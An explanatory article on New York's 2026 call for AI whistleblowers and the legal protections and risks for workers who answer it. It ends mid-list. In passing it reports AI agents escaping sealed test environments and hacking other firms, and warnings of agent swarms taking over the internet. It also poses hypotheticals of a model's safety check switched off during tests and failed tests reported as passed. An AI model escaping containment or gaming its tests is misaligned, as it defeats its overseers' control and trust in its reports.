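# The New York Attorney General's September 2026 call for AI whistleblowers

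## What the alert said and why it came in September 2026

In mid-September 2026, the office of New York Attorney General Letitia James published an industry alert inviting people with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal AI development to send it confidential complaints. The alert created no new laws or rights, so its value depends on what workers risk under existing law by responding and what that law allows the office to do with their complaints.

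A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who represents the state in court and enforces many of its laws on the public's behalf. 211 Lifeline's directory entry *New York State Attorney General* lists consumers, investors, charitable donors, wage-earners and businesses among those the office protects, along with public health, the environment and civil rights. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026) describes an office active in most of these areas in 2025, with an expansive agenda that included data privacy, antitrust and technology. It also notes that the office increasingly combined money payments with other remedies, such as outside compliance monitors and industry bans. James can sue an AI company that has broken a law her office enforces, but she is not a safety inspector for AI and cannot sue a company merely because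 it has done something dangerous.

A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing or danger that they know about from inside an organisation, usually as an employee, former employee or contractor. Law enforcers value whistleblowers most where outsiders can see little. For example, only an insider would know which test results an AI company left out of its published safety report.

The public argument in 2026 centred on companies building frontier models, loosely the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. New York's legislators defined them more precisely in the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, using computing power. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) in training. James's office does not seem to have limited its invitation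 to models of that size. In the press accounts it concerned AI products generally, so an employee of a much smaller company could answer it too.

### What the office asked for

This section takes the alert's wording from press accounts, not from the office's own text. The most detailed is *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a short staff report from FingerLakes1.com, a regional news site in upstate New York. It paraphrases the alert and doesn't quote James directly, so its phrasing may not match the alert's exactly.

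The invitation went to any worker with relevant inside knowledge. FingerLakes1.com also reports that the office directed "employees and others" with information about possible violations to its whistleblower portal. The account does not limit the invitation to engineers, an AI developer's own employees, or people who work in New York. The connection to the state is that the practices in question could put New Yorkers at risk. On this reading, the office would welcome a contractor in California who tests models for a San Francisco company as readily as a programmer in Manhattan, though New York law may not protect both equally.

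The office wanted to hear about what companies do to develop AI products, "including activity that may violate state or federal law". The emphasis on development points to what happens before a product reaches customers, such as how a company trains and tests a model and how well it contains the model during that time. If the paraphrase is faithful, the word "including" suggests that the office was also asking about activity that breaks no law.

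James said her office was monitoring cybersecurity, economic and other safety risks tied to emerging AI systems. Her mention of cybersecurity followed a summer of news about AI systems breaking into computers. The account gives no example of an economic risk, which could mean anything from fraud on consumers or investors to damage to markets. James again paired a legal duty with a broader one, adding that the technology's potential does not excuse companies from complying with the law or from protecting the public.

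For the route, the office pointed workers to the portal on its website, where they can file confidentially and without identifying themselves.

One of the laws that the office cited, the RAISE Act, was not yet in force. It requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and quickly report incidents, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about fifteen weeks after the alert. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). James's office helped to draft the act, according to the alert, and she will be able to sue companies that breach it. A worker who wrote to the office that September could give it useful background for enforcing the act from January, but presumably not grounds for a RAISE Act case over conduct that had already ended.

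The office could use other laws immediately. It cited the SHIELD Act, New York's law requiring reasonable security for residents' private information. State officials also said the office has broader civil authority over privacy, hacking, fraud and other illegal conduct, and that this authority can cover alleged violations of federal laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorised access to computers.

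The office did not name a company or an investigation. The alert is not evidence that James was already targeting a particular developer, but she may have been, since law enforcers often keep an investigation quiet in its early stages.

### The date, and a portal that was not new

Some accounts date the alert to 17 September and others to the 18th; the 17th is correct. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) reported in the state politics newsletter Capitol Confidential at 5:09 pm on Thursday 17 September that New York was "now actively soliciting" complaints from employees at AI companies. FingerLakes1.com followed at 9:35 pm. Many websites use Coordinated Universal Time in their page data, and in that standard it was already 1:35 am on the 18th, which may explain some of the confusion. The Utica Phoenix, another upstate outlet, ran its story at 10 am on the 18th.

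The office most likely issued the alert on 17 September, the latest possible date, but it may have done so a little earlier. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, a Newsday report of Monday 21 September, Spangler (2026) wrote only that the alert had come "last week".

The portal was almost seven years old in September 2026, but the Utica Phoenix headline, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026), could also easily mislead readers into thinking that the state had just built a reporting channel for AI. Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019), a law firm's note from the time, records the portal's launch on 2 October 2019. James was already attorney general then, and Constantine Cannon's *New York Poised to Become One of Most Whistleblower-Friendly Places* quotes her hope that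 it would "attract, engage, and protect whistleblowers".

The portal was meant for more than one industry, but Maimin and McGee (2019), in *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*, reported that the office saw a particular need for complaints from fields whose operations are "opaque". Its examples were a 2018 report on virtual-currency markets and its investigations into data breaches that companies had not disclosed. AI development fits that description well enough, because much of what matters for safety happens on a company's own computers, months before the public sees a product.

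James had also made this kind of appeal before. *New York Attorney General Calls for Crypto Whistleblowers to Come Forward* (Schweller, 2022) describes an investor alert she issued on 1 August 2022, after cryptocurrency prices crashed. She asked customers who believed that crypto platforms had deceived them to contact her office, and she encouraged workers in crypto companies who "may have witnessed misconduct" to file whistleblower complaints through the same portal that her office used in 2026. The 2026 alert looks like a second use of this method, but, as reported, it was addressed only to insiders and was largely about harm that had yet to happen, whereas the crypto alert was addressed first to people who had already lost money. Her office also asked in 2026 about practices that were illegal or unsafe, while James had asked workers in 2022 about misconduct.

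### The weeks around the alert

The alert came at the end of the summer, after several incidents in which, according to Spangler, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. In the best-known case, in July, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some attorneys general responded by approaching OpenAI directly. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office was joining a coalition of 15 states that wanted the company to account for the breach. Also in July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a year-long moratorium on building the large data centres that AI depends on.

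On the evening of 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on X that he had resigned. The date and details come from a personal newsletter, Hopkins (2026), *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*. Coxon was 27 and had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. By Hopkins's count the post had 104 million views within a day.

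The reply from inside the company made the episode unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science (roughly, how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), answered publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon had the inside knowledge that James's office would ask for nine days later, but he had taken it to the public rather than to a regulator.

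On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for a slowdown. The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace that day, within about nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz wrote the next morning in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

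The agreement had limits. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story from 16 September, reported that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), published the same day, warned in its full headline that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. One of Amodei's proposals bears on the same problem as the alert. He wanted frontier companies to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to it. This would let outsiders see what employees see. James's office asked employees to report what they saw, and it did not need any company's consent to ask.

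The alert was out the next day. Four days after that, on Monday 21 September, Hochul held a news conference in Manhattan to announce the first full-time hire for the state's new AI oversight office. James and the two legislators who had sponsored the RAISE Act stood with her. The news conference came too late to have prompted the alert. State officials may have planned the two together, but no account mentions such a plan.

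No source attributes James's alert to Coxon's resignation or to the executives' weekend. Spangler comes closest, writing that the governor's announcement "came after" the break-outs and placing the executives' call earlier in the month, but this gives only the order of events and concerns the governor. He mentions the alert separately, alongside the data-centre moratorium, as an example of the controls that state officials had already tried to impose. The only motive that FingerLakes1.com attributes to James is a general one, that her office was monitoring the risks of emerging AI systems.

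James's office may also have issued the alert then because it was about to gain a new law to enforce, which would explain the timing even if Coxon had never posted anything. Under that law, companies describe their own safety measures and report their own incidents, and an enforcer who has to check those statements will want insiders who can say whether they are true. This explanation is also an inference. Both explanations may be right, and we can't separate them using the dates alone. But the break-outs, the resignation and the call for a slowdown all came before the alert, so an appeal to AI workers that week was unlikely to go unnoticed.

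### Illegal and unsafe are different things

News outlets differed on what the office wanted people to report. FingerLakes1.com wrote of "unsafe or illegal" practices. Clark described the targets as companies that "may be skirting state law" and did not mention safety. The summary of Laguerre's story mentions only "unsafe conduct" and leaves out the law, while Spangler described development that is dangerous and potentially illegal. Under Clark's version, a worker who has seen something alarming but lawful has nothing to report, and Spangler's might require the conduct to be both dangerous and potentially illegal. FingerLakes1.com's "or" is probably right, because its account is the most detailed and the wording fits its description of the conduct.

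Conduct is illegal if it breaks a law that was in force at the time and that a court can apply. It is unsafe if it creates a serious risk of harm, even if no law forbids it. Deciding whether conduct is unsafe takes technical judgement, and competent people may disagree.

A lot of conduct is both dangerous and possibly illegal. A developer that guards its customers' private information poorly endangers them and may also violate the SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable security and so makes carelessness an offence. An AI agent that gets into another company's computers is a hazard and may also break the CFAA, although a law about human intruders is hard to apply to an autonomous program.

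Some conduct is illegal without being dangerous. For example, large frontier developers must register with the state from January 2027, and one that fails to register will break the law even if the model it trains is harmless.

The hardest cases involve conduct that is unsafe but lawful, and Coxon's accusation is the obvious example. Even if two companies really were racing to build something they did not know how to control, none of the laws that James's office cited forbids that as such. The SHIELD Act concerns private information, the CFAA concerns access to computers, and the RAISE Act mainly concerns disclosure and reporting. At least in the opening lines of his post, Coxon alleged irresponsibility and did not say that anyone had broken a law. Yet his was the most prominent warning from inside an AI company that month, and a reader of the alert could reasonably have thought the office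 hoped to receive warnings like it.

A lawful danger can become a legal matter if the company misdescribes it. For example, a developer may break no law by skipping a safety test, but if it then tells customers or investors that the model passed, the statement could be fraud, and James's office has authority over fraud. In such a case, an insider's evidence that the company's statements differed from what it knew is often more useful than an opinion about how dangerous the model is.

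New legislation also moves the border. Under the RAISE Act a "catastrophic risk" is, in short, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Bot Mutiny quotes the definition's list of routes to such harm, which includes expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons and a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". New York law therefore defines some of what Coxon feared as a catastrophic risk. But the duties it imposes for such risks are mostly to publish and to report, and a company that meets them may still be running a risk that its own researchers consider reckless.

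James's office can sue over a danger only if it has evidence of a violation, but evidence of a lawful danger may still help investigators decide where to look or give legislators a reason to change the law. An engineer who notices that a colleague has switched off a monitoring system, or that a manager has accepted a bad test result, is in no position to say which statute, if any, applies. The alert's broad wording lets the engineer report the problem without making that judgement. The office's lawyers must make it later, when they decide whether to sue, and a court may have to make it too if the employer finds out who complained.

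## Filing a complaint: anonymity, confidentiality and company documents

A worker who answers the alert must decide whether to give their name and whether to attach company documents. Giving a name makes the complaint easier to investigate but raises the worker's risk of being exposed. Company documents make the complaint easier to prove, but they can give the employer grounds to sue.

### From the portal to an investigator

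In 2019, portal users had to download Tor, free software that hides a person's internet address by passing the connection through several other computers, Maimin and McGee wrote. The worker then connected to the portal and uploaded a complaint and any relevant files, according to *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"*, a legal news note on the launch. Each complaint came with a unique code that let the worker keep messaging the office anonymously. The office may have changed these steps since, so the portal's own instructions are a safer guide for anyone filing now.

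The code may be the only link between the office and an anonymous worker. If the worker loses it or never logs in again, investigators can't ask what an abbreviation means or where a document came from. The first message should therefore make sense on its own.

The complaint should also be specific. "My company is reckless about safety" gives an investigator nothing to check. A more useful complaint might say that on 3 June the testing team found that a model would help users break into bank computers, that on 20 June a sales manager told a New York bank that the model had passed every security test, and that the test report is in a certain folder. An investigator could then compare the test result with the sales manager's claim, identify which records to demand, and see why the matter concerns New York. The worker should separate what they saw from what colleagues told them. They should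 also mention facts that favour the company, such as a later fix, because its lawyers will raise them. If they think the company broke a law, they should say so, because an important protection for people who share company secrets depends on it.

The press reports on the alert and the law firms' notes on the portal do not describe who reads a complaint first after it is filed, how the office ranks complaints or how long it takes. Maimin and McGee noted that in 2019 the office did not disclose whether it would monitor or report any rise in complaints. James announced the office's new ASSET Unit on 17 November 2026. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) describes it as a dedicated unit for AI safety enforcement, digital scams and privacy threats. That makes it an obvious candidate to handle AI complaints, but this is an inference, and the office may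 send portal complaints elsewhere.

The office may take no action on a whistleblower complaint, and filing one does not start a lawsuit. Migrant Insider's *New York AG Launches Online Portal to Report ICE Misconduct* reported that when the office launched a separate form in October 2025 for complaints about federal immigration agents, it warned users that filing those complaints does not start a lawsuit either. A worker who hears nothing for months may not be able to tell whether the office has rejected the complaint or is quietly investigating it.

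If the complaint interests investigators, they will probably want to question the worker, through the portal or in an interview. They may then send the company a subpoena (a legal demand for documents or testimony) or start with a milder step, such as a letter. For example, a coalition of 15 states, which the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office joined after the Hugging Face breach, wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve documents and protect employees from retaliation. The New York office could also refer the complaint to another agency, such as the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if the company seems to have misled its investors. A referral may bring in investigators with more suitable powers, but more officials would then know what the worker wrote, and perhaps who the worker is.

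### Withholding a name, or trusting the office with it

The office does not know who filed an anonymous complaint, whereas it knows who filed a confidential one but withholds the name from others. A worker who files anonymously can give their name later, but cannot become anonymous to the office again after doing so.

If a worker files anonymously, the office has no name to leak, but the contents of the complaint may still identify the worker. Suppose only five people attended the meeting at which a manager accepted a failed test. Once investigators ask about that meeting, the company has five suspects, and its computer logs may show which of them opened the test report that week. Tor doesn't prevent this, because it hides only the worker's connection. Attached files can be riskier, because they may contain the name of the account that downloaded them, and because a company can slightly vary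 the wording of each reader's copy of a sensitive document to trace leaks. If a worker files from a company laptop, the company may be able to identify them even before the office receives the complaint.

Workers can reduce these risks by leaving out details that only they know and by describing where a record is instead of attaching it. Investigators can help by making broad requests, such as asking the company for a whole year of test reports, so that the request doesn't single out one report. These precautions make the complaint slower to prove. Anonymity can also make it harder for workers to show that their employer dismissed them for complaining. Section 740, New York's law against retaliation by private employers, forbids such dismissals.

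Investigators can do more with a confidential complaint than with an anonymous one. They can check what job the worker held, judge whether someone in that job would have known the facts, and ask questions face to face. But if the case goes to court and the company's own records aren't enough to prove it, the office may need a witness to describe what a manager knew, and the company's lawyers can question that witness. The office would then have to choose between weakening its case and revealing its source.

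A whistleblower's name may also come out in a lawsuit that doesn't involve the office. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the energy company FirstEnergy with audits, and his lawyer passed FirstEnergy files to the SEC. Both companies sued him. According to Whistleblower Network News, he alleged in response that information in their lawsuit revealed him as an SEC whistleblower and made it harder for him to find work.

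### What outsiders can obtain under the Freedom of Information Law

Anyone, including the company, can request the office's records under New York's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL). An agency must release its records unless an exemption in section 87 of the N.Y. Public Officers Law applies. It needs a "particularized and specific justification" to withhold a record, and cannot refuse based on the type of record alone.

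The exemption for records compiled for law enforcement is the most important one for whistleblowers. It applies only to the extent that releasing a record would cause certain harms, such as interfering with an investigation or court case, or identifying a confidential source. The risk of identifying a source can still justify withholding a record after the case ends, when interference becomes a weaker reason.

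In *Matter of Friedman v Rice*, Judge Rivera (2017) wrote for New York's highest court that an agency treating a source as confidential must show either that it expressly promised confidentiality or that one can reasonably infer it from the circumstances. The case concerned a man who wanted the prosecutors' file on his conviction in the 1980s. A lower court had treated the statements of all witnesses who did not testify as confidential, and the high court rejected that blanket rule. A complaint through a portal that the office advertises as confidential probably meets Rivera's test. A worker who telephones an investigator instead would be wise to get a promise of confidentiality in writing.

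The privacy exemption lets an agency withhold information if releasing it would be "an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". *Anthony L. Meola v. John Doe 1* (FindLaw), a 2020 trial court ruling, tested this exemption. Someone had told a county health department that Meola and his family were ignoring a pandemic quarantine. Meola sued the unknown complainant for defamation and asked the county for the name, first under FOIL and then by subpoena. The judge refused both requests. He compared the complaint to a call to a police tip line and found that the name was irrelevant to how the department had investigated. Another New York decision (Justia, 2022) also treated releasing a complaining teacher's identity ten years after the investigation as an unwarranted invasion of privacy.

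These rulings are encouraging for whistleblowers, but neither guarantees secrecy. The county in Meola's case took no position on the subpoena and said it would comply with a court order, so the complainant's privacy depended on the judge. FOIL allows agencies to withhold exempt records but doesn't require them to, and its exemptions don't determine what a company can obtain through a lawsuit.

The trade-secret exemption protects the company, but it also matters to workers because it makes a document they send in confidence less likely to reach a competitor. New York courts read it as two exemptions, according to a decision on FindLaw. One covers proven trade secrets. The other covers other kinds of confidential business information, if the party resisting release shows that disclosure would cause substantial competitive injury. This second exemption refers to information that an agency received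 from a business, so it is unclear whether it covers a document that an employee sent without permission. The company would have a simpler case if it could prove that the document was a trade secret.

### The federal immunity for trade secrets

A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An AI company's source code and training methods could easily qualify, and so could some unpublished test results. Theft of a trade secret is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison under 18 U.S.C. § 1832. But prosecutors must show that the person intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner. People who inform a regulator rarely intend that, so they are more likely to face a lawsuit from their employer than prosecution.

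The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers an immunity against both. It is in section 1833(b) of title 18, part of the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, and it has these elements:

- The worker must disclose the secret "in confidence". A confidential message to the attorney general's office should qualify, but a post on X would not.
- The recipient must be a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney. James's investigators are state officials. The attorney can be the worker's own, and the secret can reach the official indirectly, for example through that attorney.
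- The worker must disclose it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The worker only has to suspect a violation, and the suspicion may turn out to be wrong.

A worker who meets these conditions is not liable, criminally or civilly, under any federal or state trade-secret law. The section also allows people to include trade secrets in court filings under seal, which keeps them out of public view. It requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that fails to mention it can still sue the worker for taking a trade secret, but cannot recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment) or lawyers' fees under the federal act.

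Pircio's case shows how the immunity works. In 2020 prosecutors indicted the speaker of the Ohio House in a scandal that implicated a former subsidiary of FirstEnergy. According to FirstEnergy and Pircio's employer, Clearsulting, Clearsulting dismissed him on 30 July, and he then downloaded 57 files of confidential FirstEnergy information from a shared workspace. He gave them to his lawyer, who gave them to the government. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio*, federal judge Calabrese (2021) dismissed the trade-secret claims before the companies could begin collecting evidence.

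The companies argued that Pircio might not have acted "solely" to report a violation. Calabrese called this speculation and wrote that, even if Pircio's motives were not entirely pure, the companies had not alleged that he gave the files to anyone except his lawyer and, through him, the government. The companies also argued that the immunity covered handing over the files but not taking them. Calabrese rejected that too, partly because immunity for handing over a document would be nearly worthless if the worker were liable for obtaining it. I find this reasoning persuasive, but it is one trial judge's view, and courts in New York don't have to follow it.

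Other workers have had to wait longer to learn whether they are immune. Calabrese contrasted Pircio with an employee of the insurer Unum, whom cameras had filmed leaving the office with boxes of documents on nights and weekends. The judge in that case refused to dismiss the company's claims at the outset because nothing before the court showed whether the man was a whistleblower or whether he had given his lawyer all the documents. Pircio's lawyer had written a letter stating exactly who had received the files, and the companies had attached it to their own complaint. A clear record like this is valuable because an immunity that takes a year of litigation to establish protects a worker much less than one that ends the case at once.

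The immunity does not cover violations of other kinds of law, such as breaking into a computer to get the evidence. The companies also sued Pircio under the CFAA, but that claim failed for a separate reason, because he had used access he already had and had not hacked anything. The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of the CFAA a few months later in *Van Buren v. United States*, ruling that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Calabrese left parts of the companies' contract and Ohio-law claims undecided, and the companies could pursue those in state court.

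The most serious gap for AI workers comes from the words "suspected violation of law". The alert, as reported, invites reports of unsafe practices as well as illegal ones, but James cannot widen a federal immunity. If a researcher sends the office a secret training method with a note saying that it is legal but could be catastrophic, the researcher is not reporting a suspected violation. On the plain wording, the immunity does not apply, although this is a reading of the text and not a court's ruling. The RAISE Act raises a similar problem until it takes effect in January.

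Often the worker will also honestly suspect something illegal, such as a false statement to customers about the danger. The complaint should then say so. A worker who isn't sure can ask a lawyer first. The immunity covers disclosure to an attorney for "investigating" a suspected violation, so the worker doesn't need to settle the legal question beforehand. A worker who suspects no violation at all can still describe the danger in general terms and leave the secret out.

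### Where confidentiality agreements stop

Most workers at AI companies have also signed contracts. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to reveal the company's information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise it. Courts are reluctant to enforce either against someone who reports suspected lawbreaking to the responsible agency, because the public has an interest in the government finding out about it.

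The extent of that reluctance is less certain. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) describes the case of Joshua Callington, who audited working conditions for the company UL and became a named source for a New York Times article on child labour. UL found that he had transferred more than 76,000 documents to his own possession, and sued him. In August 2025 a federal judge in Illinois held that public policy did not protect him from liability for giving confidential information to the newspaper. She accepted that whistleblowers "may receive some protection" when they take such information to an appropriate government authority, which is limited reassurance for a worker about to upload company documents.

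A worker has stronger protection where a statute or regulation deals with the contract directly. The SEC forbids companies to impede reports to it about possible securities violations, and Arnold & Porter count 34 enforcement actions it has brought over agreements that were too restrictive. New York's False Claims Act protects people who send documents to the state, even when doing so breaches a contract or a duty to their employer. This protection applies only if their sole purpose is to stop violations of that act, which concerns cheating the government out of money. It might help a worker whose employer lied to win a state contract, but it would not help one who reports an inadequate safety test on a product the state never bought.

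The contract argument, like the trade-secret immunity, is therefore weakest when the conduct being reported is lawful. A court then has less reason to set the agreement aside. The employer might still lose, or might not sue because of the publicity, but the worker would be taking a real risk.

OpenAI's exit agreements show why this subject worries people in the industry. Until 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. For early employees, that could be most of their wealth. Such a promise can silence people even if no court would enforce it against a report to the government, because few will risk so much money on their own reading of the law.

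The terms became public in May 2024. OpenAI then said it would not cancel former employees' vested equity, and it released most of them from their non-disparagement obligations. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI, connects this episode with the "Right to Warn" letter of the same year, whose signatories included current and former employees of AI companies. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) points out that the letter asked companies for voluntary commitments, which workers would struggle to enforce. Newsday reported that, in a letter dated 1 July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers from raising concerns.

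The law has changed since then, mostly in California. SB 53, the state's frontier AI transparency law, took effect at the start of 2026. It restricts the confidentiality agreements that covered companies can impose and requires some of them to set up anonymous reporting channels, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. This helps many frontier AI workers because many of the largest developers are in California, but SB 53 may not cover a complaint to New York's attorney general. Companies may also have rewritten their agreements since 2024, so it is safer for workers to read the version they signed, and any later release, than to rely on what they have heard.

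### One researcher, three kinds of evidence

Suppose the worker who knows about the bank is a researcher on the testing team. She has the internal test results, a copy of some of the model's source code, and chat messages in which managers discuss the sale. She suspects fraud because the sales manager told the bank that the model had passed tests it had failed.

The safest thing to send is her own account of what happened, with dates and the location of each record. The test results are the next safest, because she received them in the ordinary course of her job and they bear directly on the suspected fraud. If they are a trade secret, sending them in confidence to James's office, solely to report the suspected fraud, is close to the main situation the federal immunity covers. She should send only the report that contradicts the sales manager, not the team's whole archive. Her employer could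 still claim that she broke her contract, but it would be asking a court to punish her for giving the state evidence of a suspected fraud.

The chat messages are riskier, but they may be her best evidence. The test results show that the model failed, while a message might show that the sales manager knew. Her risk depends partly on how she got the messages. Those from a channel she belongs to are much safer than those from a private channel she entered with a colleague's password, which could expose her to a claim under the CFAA. Ordinary conversation may not be a trade secret, in which case the trade-secret immunity wouldn't help and she would have to rely on the weaker protections against a contract claim. She should leave out any messages that contain colleagues' personal details. Some messages may contain advice from the company's lawyers, which is normally privileged, so the company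 can keep it out of a case. She should ask a lawyer before sending any of those, since they could cause trouble for the investigators as well as for her. If the channel is small, the company might also work out that she was the source, as with the five people at the meeting.

She should probably not send the source code. It is likely to be among the company's most valuable secrets, and very little of it relates to what the sales manager told the bank. Taking a lot of irrelevant code would help the company argue that she had another purpose, such as helping a competitor, and that the word "solely" therefore excludes her from the immunity. If she had to enter a part of the system that was closed to her, she may also have broken computer-access laws that the immunity does not cover. A thief could also steal the copy on her home computer.

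Code can occasionally be the evidence itself, such as when a few lines switch off a safety check whenever the testing team runs the model. Even then, she can give the office the file name, the date of the change and a description of what it does, and the office can demand the code from the company. If she fears that someone will delete it first, she should say so and take legal advice about keeping a copy. She should not delete anything to hide what she has done. Callington deleted files from his laptop after sharing them, and his employer's investigators still found out.

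## Protection from retaliation and its gaps

An employer that works out who complained can retaliate without suing, by dismissing the worker, blocking a promotion or warning other companies against hiring them. Section 740 forbids private employers to do this, and New York's legislature considerably widened its protections from January 2022. But the law mainly helps workers after the harm is done, because they normally have to prove in court that the employer retaliated.

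### Whom and what Section 740 covers

Before the change, the section covered only people who worked for pay "under the control and direction of an employer", according to Thomson Reuters' *Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2021). The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, also covers former employees and some independent contractors.

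Former employees can often speak more freely than current ones, but the company can still hurt them. The section forbids the company from harming their current or future employment, for example by telling a new employer that they leak secrets. It also forbids employers to "penalize" people for a protected report, which seems to include cancelling a former employee's equity. OpenAI's exit agreements created that risk until 2024.

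A contractor qualifies only if they are an individual who does work that furthers the company's business and does not employ anyone. A freelance tester qualifies, but may not if they have a paid assistant. The definition also leaves out unpaid advisers and job applicants.

Retaliation includes reporting, or threatening to report, the immigration status of a worker or their family member. This protection is useful in an industry that employs many researchers on visas, but their biggest risk is losing their job. Someone on an H-1B visa who loses their job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country, and a retaliation lawsuit is very unlikely to finish that quickly.

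Workers can use the section if their employer punishes them for any of these acts:

- telling a supervisor or a "public body" about a practice of the employer, or threatening to tell them
- giving information to a public body that is investigating the practice, or testifying before it
- objecting to the practice or refusing to take part in it.

An engineer who refuses to switch off a monitoring system can have a retaliation claim even if she never contacts the government. The protection also covers employees whose job includes raising problems, so a company can't argue that a safety tester who reported a bad result was only doing her ordinary work.

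The term "public body" covers James's office, other state and federal agencies, the courts, the police, and any member of Congress or of a state legislature, but not journalists or the public. If Coxon had posted his warning on X while working in New York and Anthropic had fired him for it, he would have had to persuade a court that the post was a way of "objecting". That argument might have failed even if his fears were well founded.

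### A violation or a danger

The worker must reasonably believe either that the employer's conduct breaks a law, rule or regulation, or that it "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The laws can be federal, state or local, and they include executive orders and court rulings.

Reasonable belief is much easier to establish than what the old test required. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), New York's highest court held that a worker had to show an actual violation, and that an honest and reasonable mistake was not enough. A worker fired for reporting a suspected crime could therefore lose in court if the company had stayed just inside the law. Under the current wording, the worker can be wrong but must have had good reasons for the belief. A test report or a colleague's written warning would help to show those reasons, but a rumour probably would not.

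The danger ground makes the alert's invitation to report "unsafe" practices less risky to accept than it first appears. Suppose a company plans to release a model that gives good instructions for making a nerve agent, and no law forbids the release. An employee who reports this to James's office has a strong argument that the danger is both substantial and specific. But the ground covers only dangers to health and safety. An employee who reports a model that might crash a stock market without physically hurting anyone would need to suspect a violation of law to be protected.

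The protection from retaliation also covers a whistleblower's job but not her disclosure of documents. A researcher who reports a danger that involves no lawbreaking, and attaches a trade secret to her report, could have a good claim against her employer for firing her and still be sued for disclosing the secret.

Section 740 also requires the reported conduct to be a practice "of the employer". Many people who test AI models work for a separate testing firm, not for the developer. If one of them reports the developer, Section 740, read literally, does not cover her report, even though the developer is her employer's client and may press the firm to dismiss her. A court might read the words more generously, particularly if the testing firm took part in the conduct, for example by leaving a failed test out of its report.

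### Telling a supervisor first

Before going to a public body, a worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. A supervisor is anyone who directs the worker's work, or any manager with authority to correct the violation. The statute doesn't define a reasonable opportunity. A few days might be enough to close an exposed database, while retraining a model could take months.

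The worker can skip this step in five situations:

- The danger to public health or safety is imminent and serious.
- The worker reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment.
- One could reasonably expect the practice to endanger the welfare of a minor.
- The worker reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to someone.
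- The worker reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the practice.

The exceptions for concealment and for a supervisor who already knows are likely to be the most useful at an AI company. Much of the evidence is in chat messages and logs that are easy to delete, and the manager who should hear the complaint will often be the person who accepted the failed test. The exception for minors could matter for chatbots that children use. But a worker who relies on an exception risks a court later deciding that it didn't apply, so a short email to a supervisor may be worth sending even when it seems pointless.

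That email shows the company who is worried, so if a subpoena about the same problem arrives two months later, the company will know whom to suspect. The alert encourages workers to come forward anonymously, but the law that protects their jobs generally calls for them to have spoken to their boss. The section does not require the warning to be signed, so an anonymous note that reaches a supervisor might be enough, but the worker would later have to prove that they sent it.

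The duty applies only to workers who take the problem to a public body on their own initiative, not to those who answer questions from a public body already investigating the practice. If James's investigators contact a second employee after receiving a complaint, he can answer without telling his supervisor. A worker would seem to have a weak case for claiming that the alert itself began an inquiry and that she was only responding to it, because the exemption concerns inquiries into a practice of her own employer and the alert named no company.

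### What a worker can win in court

The worker has two years from the retaliation to sue, and can ask for a jury. They can sue in the county where the retaliation happened, where they live, or where the employer has its main office. If they win, the court may order:

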